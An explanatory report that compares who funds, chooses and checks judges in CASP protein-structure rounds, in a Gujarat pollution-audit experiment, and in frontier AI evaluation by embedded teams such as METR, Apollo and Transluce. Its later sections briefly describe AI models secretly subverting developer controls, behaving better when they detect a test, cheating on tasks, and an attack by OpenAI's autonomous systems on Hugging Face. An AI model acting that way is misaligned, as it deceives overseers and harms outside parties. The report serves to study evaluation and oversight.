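Publishing the results does not stop competitors from overstating their success. According to Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category*, a team from Boston and Stony Brook won the protein complexes category in 2024. A second Boston University article, *Predicting the Future of Protein Science* (2025), cited the official evaluator's report for the claim that the team's models beat all others by a wide margin.

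The second article gives the team's number as 274, which belongs to the kozakovvajda group in CASP's tables. But Kiharalab led the assessors' official ranking for complexes, and kozakovvajda had done well only on interfaces. The university's first article limits the wide margin to antibodies and the molecules they bind, which fits the organizers' praise for the group's antibody results much better. The second article seems to present a strong result in one difficult part of the category as a victory in the whole category. The university may also have relied on a different ranking, such as CAPRI's.

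The assessors were much less positive about the category as a whole. Zhang and colleagues called the prediction of complexes an unsolved challenge. More than 30 percent of the targets were very hard, especially the antibody targets. Each group got only about a quarter of those right, so a team can be far ahead of its rivals on such targets and still fail on most of them.

The Xinhua report by Mao and Yang on the Nankai and Tianjin team's success at CASP17 was more specific. The team used a system called EnsembleFold, which runs several prediction programs and then selects among the structures they produce. Its reported first places were:

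- **Single proteins:** first by combined score and by accuracy of the overall structure.
- **Number of copies of each chain in a complex:** first by accuracy.
- **Immune complexes, and complexes overall:** first in the opening stage and in the two stages combined.
- **Complexes of protein with RNA or DNA:** first among servers, with both stages combined.
- **Accuracy estimates:** first on all three sets of models.

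In CASP17, the organizers did not tell predictors of complexes how many copies of each chain to model until the second stage. Mao and Yang do not report where the team ranked in the second stage alone, or how it compared with expert groups on complexes of protein with RNA or DNA.

A day later, Hu Mengwei (2026) reported the team's success in the Tianjin Daily article *超算与人工智能融合赋能生命科学*, citing the city's science and technology bureau, but omitted most of these details. The article lists first places in five kinds of task without mentioning stages or measures.

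Neither article quotes an assessor, gives a score or names a runner-up. The team probably took its rankings from the automatic tables, which were due online the day before the conference. The claims may well be correct, but they can't yet be checked against the assessors' papers, which will probably take months. Those papers may qualify a first-place ranking. In 2024, for example, the assessors' paper on complexes reported no significant difference between the top three groups.

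Neither article says whether one entry took all the first places in 2026 or several entries from the team shared them. The result is more impressive if it was one. The team may have had more than one entry, since Wei Zheng, the Nankai professor who co-led it, spoke for the "Zheng group" at the 2024 conference, and that year's table contains entries called Zheng, Zheng-Server and Zheng-Multimer.

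## Who pays, who advises and who knows whom

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded CASP's Prediction Center through a grant from 2012 to 2025. NIH funds many laboratories that might compete, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one of them. When the grant ended, Google DeepMind, which had come first in the 2018 and 2020 rounds, gave CASP enough money for about a year.

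### The grant and the gift

The grant went to the University of California, Davis, with the organizer Krzysztof Fidelis in charge. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024, the same amount NIH paid in 2021. Two years of funding at that rate, enough for one round, come to about $1.28 million, or about $10 for each of the more than 128,000 submissions CASP16 received.

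The grant paid for the Center's routine work. Its summary says the Center also coordinates the assessors and programs new measures when they need them, but doesn't mention paying the assessors.

The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. The journal Science and the health news site STAT reported that the grant had lapsed and that the Center's two staff members had received termination notices. In July 2025, STAT reported that DeepMind had made a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about twelve months. If that year cost about as much as a year under the grant, the gift was worth roughly $640,000.

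It is unclear who paid for all of CASP17. Twelve months of funding from July 2025 would have run out in July 2026, before the prediction season closed and before most of the judging. Either the Center made its gift last longer or somebody else contributed. NIH may have renewed its grant, but no later award is publicly known. The website's footer still lists an NIH institute as CASP's sponsor, though it may be out of date. The CASP17 page gives no amounts or dates for the funding. CASP should publish them there, since one of the possible funders makes software that CASP tests.

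The organizers' overview of CASP16 also omits the gift from its funding statement, which lists only the NIH grant. Kryshtafovych and colleagues submitted the paper in October 2025, about three months after the gift. The statement is accurate, because the NIH grant paid for the 2024 round. But the overview discusses how well AlphaFold and its competitors perform, and readers might have liked to know that AlphaFold's maker was by then supporting the Center.

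### What the gift could influence

DeepMind has a stake in what CASP tests. Its latest version of AlphaFold, AlphaFold3, came out in 2024. Scientific American notes that it also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs, and CASP17 has categories for several of these interactions. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, also owns a drug-discovery business, Isomorphic Labs, which would benefit from a reputation for predicting them well.

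The gift went to CASP, and nothing suggests that any of it went to the assessors. If it influenced anything, it was therefore most likely the organizers' decisions, such as which targets to accept, which categories to open and how to describe AlphaFold's results. The Center's staff might also feel grateful to the company that saved their jobs. But altering a score would be difficult and risky, because outsiders can recalculate it from the published models.

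The organizers do not appear to have favored the donor after the gift. In the 2026 call for targets, CASP told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can predict well is probably too easy, and added, "If it struggles, we want it." The organizers also wrote that the 2024 results suggested a plateau in some key areas, a conclusion that a donor in the field would be unlikely to welcome.

If anything, choosing targets that AlphaFold3 gets wrong puts DeepMind's program at a disadvantage. Suppose AlphaFold3 and a rival each get 60 percent of all targets right and their failures are unrelated. On the targets AlphaFold3 gets wrong, the rival would still score 60 percent and AlphaFold3 zero, although the two are equally good. The real effect will be smaller because the organizers offered this criterion only as a rule of thumb, and because many rival methods build on AlphaFold and fail on the same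 targets.

Early reports from CASP17 don't show favoritism either. Mao and Yang don't mention a DeepMind entry in their article on the Nankai and Tianjin team's success, and if DeepMind didn't enter, it can't have been favored.

The hope of another gift may influence CASP's organizers more than the first one. DeepMind cannot take back money that CASP has already spent, but organizers who need more next year have a reason not to annoy a possible donor. They may have needed money most in the summer of 2026, when the twelve months were ending and the judging was about to start. DeepMind may also have lost interest by then. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that it moved some of the team to its Gemini models and others to Isomorphic Labs.

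### Help that doesn't come as money

CASP also relies on donated data and computing. Before the 2024 round, the developers of ColabFold, a public version of AlphaFold2, agreed to share their models of CASP's protein targets with all predictors. Guillaume Brysbaert of the University of Lille offered to generate 6,000 to 9,000 predictions for most targets, using a method that many groups lacked the computing power to run. Björn Wallner, who developed the method, has competed in CASP. Some donors therefore have a stake in the results. Giving everyone the output of the same method can also influence what the whole field submits.

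Timing was the safeguard in both cases. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Message Board* (2024), the organizers planned to release ColabFold's models only after the automatic servers had submitted their own, and to use Brysbaert's in a separate test where groups had to pick the best five from the set. Everybody received the same material, so these gifts gave nobody an obvious advantage.

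Drug companies supplied four sets of ligand targets for the same round, including one with over 200 small molecules that bind to the same protein. A company could offer only molecules that its preferred software handles well. It would gain little from this unless it or a partner was competing, and there is no evidence that any company did it. The larger risk is that the molecules companies are willing to release may not be typical of the ones they work on.

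### Competitors on the advisory board

CASP's scientific advisory board includes the competitors David Baker and John Jumper; David Jones, a former DeepMind consultant; and Nick Grishin, who was an assessor as recently as 2024. Another member, Andrzej Joachimiak of Argonne National Laboratory, has co-written papers in which the laboratories that supply targets examine the predictions.

CASP17's page still lists Jumper under Google DeepMind, although Engadget reports that he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. A reader would therefore think that CASP's donor still had an employee on the board. It probably did have one at the time of the gift, because a draft page that CASP had online in January 2026 lists the same seven people, though much of that page's text was left over from CASP16.

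The board most obviously influences the choice of categories, on which the organizers have consulted it. A member whose laboratory had a promising antibody method, for example, might push for a category on antibodies. The organizers make the final decision, and the board has no published role in scoring or ranking. Nobody has shown that a member steered CASP toward their own strengths. The 2026 categories are mostly problems on which current methods, including those that made Baker and Jumper famous, do badly.

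Competitors' advice is useful because they often know first which problems have become too easy. CASP could keep this benefit and reduce the risk by publishing the board's recommendations and having members state which categories their laboratories plan to enter.

### Assessors who work with the organizers

Janani Durairaj, who is assessing ligands in 2026, works at the University of Basel, as does the CASP organizer Torsten Schwede. They have organized a workshop together, and both helped write the paper on the 2022 ligand assessment, although CASP's list of assessors for that category names only Patrick Walters.

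Durairaj therefore knew the job before CASP appointed her. So did Ronan Keegan, who co-wrote two of the 2022 assessments and is assessing difficult proteins and complexes. Both names are new on the recent lists of assessors, so counting new names slightly overstates how thoroughly CASP rotates its assessors.

A close colleague of an organizer may hesitate to criticize the organizers' choice of targets or scores. CASP's ban on competing does not cover colleagues at an assessor's own university, and the assessor might favor their entries. Hiding entrants' names makes this harder, and publishing the scores helps others detect it. There is no evidence that Durairaj has favored anyone.

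Organizers and assessors work together in many other categories. In its 2024 call for targets, the Protein Structure Prediction Center cited the 2022 assessments of five categories, and each has at least one organizer among its authors. Andriy Kryshtafovych co-wrote those on single proteins and protein complexes, Maya Topf the one on RNA, and Schwede the one on ligands. Moult and Kryshtafovych both worked on the paper about ensembles. The organizers may have taken part mainly because they knew the data. But readers looking for an outsider's opinion get one that an organizer helped to write. A short statement of who did what would show how much this matters.

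Some assessors have also published with competitors. The 2026 call for targets cites *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (2025), a preprint about an RNA contest on the website Kaggle. Eric Westhof, who is assessing RNA in CASP17, is one of its 59 authors, as are Moult, Kryshtafovych, Baker and Rhiju Das, whose laboratory probably runs several of the servers in the round. With so many authors, some may hardly know one another. The field is so small that if CASP barred assessors from judging anyone they had ever published with, it would have very few qualified assessors left. It would be more practical to have assessors declare recent joint work and let a second team check the categories where there is a lot of it.

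### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

None of these ties has been shown to bias a CASP result, but nobody has tested for such bias by changing who pays or who appoints the assessors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, compared the usual way of hiring auditors with a new one.

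Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and water. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

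In practice, factories could shop for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

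- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- **Repeat checks:** engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

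Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know this would happen. For particles in smoke, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73 percent at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

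Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors still placed 39 percent of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the colleges, so the reform did not end misreporting.

Some firms audited factories under both systems at once, and they reported differently depending on who had hired them. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories under the new system, so the reform is unlikely to have worked just by attracting more honest auditors.

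Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in over 70 percent of its actions against factories at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of those against factories just over it. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

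The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated effect on pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good evidence that the extreme readings were real, since the same factories had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

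The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because factories got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also support one another. An auditor whom a factory can replace has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checks the readings. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked.

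### Where CASP stands in comparison

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judge | The factory | Researchers, at random | The organizers |
| Where the money comes from | The factory | A central pool | NIH until 2025, then a gift from DeepMind |
| Who checks the judge | The regulator, on paper | Engineering colleges | Readers, and a second team in some categories |
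| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |

Like the new system, CASP avoids the main cause of trouble under the old one. A predictor can't choose its assessor, pay them or replace them after a bad result, whereas AI companies often choose who evaluates their models. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. CASP isn't a market, but by then it had separated predictors from assessors for almost 20 years.

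Gujarat also gives a reason not to rely on rotation. Factories there already had to change auditors after three years, but false reports continued because the factories could choose another lenient auditor. Rotation probably works better in CASP, where the people being judged don't choose the replacement.

The size of the effects in Gujarat doesn't apply to CASP. Factories there faced fines and closure, and their auditors depended on them for business. CASP's assessors don't depend on any competitor for their income, so there was much less bias to remove.

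DeepMind's gift weakens the protection that a central pool provides. The money still reaches CASP without passing through the assessors, but for about a year much of it came from one company with an interest in the results. Similarly, if one large factory had paid for all of Gujarat's audits, the auditors would still have had fixed pay and random assignments, but whoever ran the pool would have had a reason to please that factory.

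More donors would reduce this problem. So would a commitment of several years, because the organizers would not have to look for money in the middle of a round. Entry fees are less promising. If the 110 research groups in CASP16 split the cost of a round equally, each would pay about $11,600, which would keep out many of the small laboratories and newcomers that CASP wants to attract. Companies could pay more than universities, but only if the amount was fixed in advance and did not depend on their results.

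## Who tests frontier AI systems now

Each frontier AI developer tests its own models and decides which outsiders may examine them before release. No committee like CASP's organizers sets the same test for every developer and appoints people to judge the results. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see far more than earlier outsiders could, but the companies chose them and control part of what they publish.

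### What developers test themselves

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do, which dangers they tested for and which safeguards they added. Their own employees do most of the testing.

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. For GPT-5, they tested, among other things, how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived people and how well it could carry out cyberattacks. The teams use their own methods, and OpenAI treats their work as a supplement to its own tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so a reader of a card can't tell whether OpenAI left any out.

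Some evaluators also publish their own reports. One is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR also sometimes tests other companies' models without their involvement, but only after release. An outsider needs an American company's permission to test its best model before release.

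Even with permission, outsiders usually saw only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors all of its agents. And a model may notice the test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research tests models for deception and would gain work from embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this argument. But it has a good example, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it.

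### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. As in a CASP round, one team examined several competitors over the same period. But the companies had volunteered, so a developer that expected a bad result could have stayed away.

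In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports (see also Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

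On 5 November, METR published two reports on its work at Anthropic. One estimated how much faster the company was improving its models, a speedup partly due to AI now doing some of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October. That is about half a year's work for one person, which is not much for a company of Anthropic's size. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount.

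METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. CASP's assessors also start from scores that somebody else calculated, but the Prediction Center, which calculates them, does not compete.

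METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, since a rival could use details of how Anthropic trains its models. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers who doubt METR's estimate have to trust either METR or Anthropic, because they can't recalculate it the way they could recalculate a CASP ranking from the published models.

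The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's own assessment from August. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and thought they might already have done so. Like a CASP assessor, METR looked at evidence from the people under test and decided for itself what it meant.

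### How independent METR is

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says on its *About METR* page that it is funded mainly by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier developers. The British government's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. AI companies do give METR large amounts of free tokens to run their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but it would lose more if they withdrew access to their internal models.

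*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and easy to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would often be barred from auditing the company.

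Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. The comparison with banks fails here, because a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor whose conclusions it dislikes. But METR can be useful without authority over Anthropic. CASP's assessors can't order predictors to do anything either, and they influence the field through what they publish. METR's most important rights are therefore its rights to publish and to say what Anthropic has removed. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, the public would at least know that it had done so.

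Social ties are harder to judge. Protein modelers also know one another well, but CASP can hide the competitors' names from its assessors. An evaluator working from Anthropic's office knows whose models they are testing, so anonymity is not possible.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in September 2026 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named its partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each partner will do. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

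| Assessor | What it examines | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed | METR sets the priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is planned |
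| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a fuller study is planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Goodfire's job differs from the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's advice may make the models safer, but it is not much like an outside assessment, because OpenAI's researchers would use it to improve their own work.

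Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward them for subverting controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
- They have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

If all four claims hold, OpenAI has much better grounds for trusting the models than if they had only passed a final test. But the third claim depends on the fourth, because an undetectable attempt would not appear in the record.

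Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that team's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a few models, selected tests, many records of earlier test and training runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

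### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and at least one of the models it will study is of this kind. This rule removes much of the public benefit of embedding, since a main reason for embedding was to learn about models before their release. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee, which is above the managers whose tests it is judging but still inside the OpenAI organization.

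Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. These reasons can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the evidence for an unfavorable finding will often be confidential. Apollo can at least explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

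Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumors and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI would not confirm something.

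Outside assessors are also restricted in when they can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for these assessors that include time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding that one of OpenAI's tests is badly designed.

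Several safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

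The program is narrower than what Altman promised, but some signs suggest that the relationships will deepen, as OpenAI expects. OpenAI says in its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that it recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to another such assessment. Transluce expects broader and deeper access for its second study, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

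### Government institutes

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models. The British one opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, also began as an AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

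In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published their findings. OpenAI named both institutes among its outside testers in its 2025 survey answers. It gave the testers of its o3 model early versions as well as the versions it was considering for release.

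These arrangements were voluntary. A developer could not choose a more lenient government tester in Britain or the United States, but it could decline to take part. Like METR, the institutes do not need a developer's cooperation to test models that anyone can download. CAISI, for example, published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

The institutes run on taxpayers' money, so they do not depend on AI companies for funding, but politicians can change what they study. The British government, for example, renamed its institute and gave it a stronger focus on security and crime. In the spring of 2026, the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized the state of government testing and reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

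The next table compares the main arrangements. Transluce represents OpenAI's program because it has published its terms in detail.

| | Developer's own staff | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Governments set them up; developers agree to take part |
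| Who pays? | The developer | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free tokens | Not OpenAI, except for computing and equipment | Taxpayers |
| What can it see? | Whatever the company shows its staff | Internal tools, data and employees | A few models, selected tests and records | Models, sometimes before release |
| Who sets the questions? | The developer | METR proposes topics; Anthropic agrees to access | Transluce and OpenAI, by agreement | The institutes, under their governments |
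| Who decides what comes out? | The developer | METR, but Anthropic can redact | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models | The institutes, within their agreements with developers |
| Is it ever replaced? | No | Access is ongoing; Anthropic can end it | The pilot ends after six weeks | They are standing bodies |

In CASP, by contrast, the competitors decide none of these things for their own assessors. The embedded evaluators are most like CASP's assessors in their funding, since METR and Transluce take no fee from the company they examine, but they differ most in being chosen by that company. In the Gujarat pollution audits, the factories both chose and paid their auditors, and both practices were part of the problem. Nobody has shown how much bias remains when a company chooses its evaluators without paying them.

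### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluation, and Meta refused to sign.

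Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff. Outside evaluators are not required if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through a full risk assessment, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

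The second exception reflects a real shortage of evaluators, since few groups can do this work and the same ones keep appearing. But it also weakens the incentive to fix the shortage. A developer that offers little time or poor access may find no evaluator willing to do the work, and can then go ahead without an outside evaluation. The European AI Office can question whether the developer made a serious search.

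The Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission chooses the evaluator, and the developer can't refuse. These evaluations are a backup for doubtful cases rather than a routine test of every model. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to start in August 2026.

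California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

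New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and does not require them to let outsiders test their models.

The main commitment in Washington is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the signing companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If six weeks of limited access is enough to fulfill it, the Accord doesn't require very much of the companies.

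In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier developers, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so complying with a law modeled on its own practice would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

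Sacks's objection is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, but not a reason to keep outside testing voluntary. Each company already writes its own rules, including the ones about who may examine it. A law that took that choice away would deserve Sacks's criticism less than one that required every developer to hire an evaluator it likes.

### Standards for independence

People who write about evaluation broadly agree on what independence means, but they have set it down in several documents. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR and Transluce each have a conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI's protocols have a section on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts. Financial independence is the easiest of these conditions to check. Operational independence is more doubtful, since an embedded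 evaluator needs the company's computers, data and goodwill to do its job.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to set a common minimum standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which evaluators work, including independence, access and openness about the terms. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI, but this does not mean that OpenAI has agreed to meet the standard. An evaluator can use AEF-1 to report that its access was poor, and readers can then compare evaluations.

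AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has a more ambitious plan. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that auditors should check developers' safety claims with deep access to private information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week pilot belongs near the bottom of this scale. The top level would be very hard to reach under agreements like OpenAI's, because an auditor who sees only what the company approves can't rule out deception.

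*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, recommends that developers start now with assessments of how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether their models pursue the goals the developers intend (alignment). It also recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that evaluators have a clear route for raising serious concerns. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access fits the recommendation for continuous assessment better than OpenAI's fixed-term pilots do. OpenAI has given Transluce a route for complaints that leads to a board committee.

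Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said after Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Her point holds even though Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. If another team can't repeat a test, readers can't tell whether a surprising result came from the model or from the people who examined it.

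## Disputes and experiments over who judges AI results

Developers also compete on public tests of what their models can do, especially in mathematics. People have argued about who paid for the questions, who saw them early and who marked the answers, even though these tests should be easier to judge than safety, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. The table shows who held each role in six cases.

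| Case | Organizer | Competitors | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | OpenAI and other developers | A program that compares answers |
| Chatbot Arena, a public vote on chatbots | The Arena's operators | Developers | Visitors to the website |
| The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | The Olympiad | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, unofficially | Olympiad officials for DeepMind; graders chosen by OpenAI for OpenAI |
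| First Proof, a set of research questions | Four mathematicians | OpenAI, Anthropic and three other teams in the latest round | About 30 referees, then the editors |
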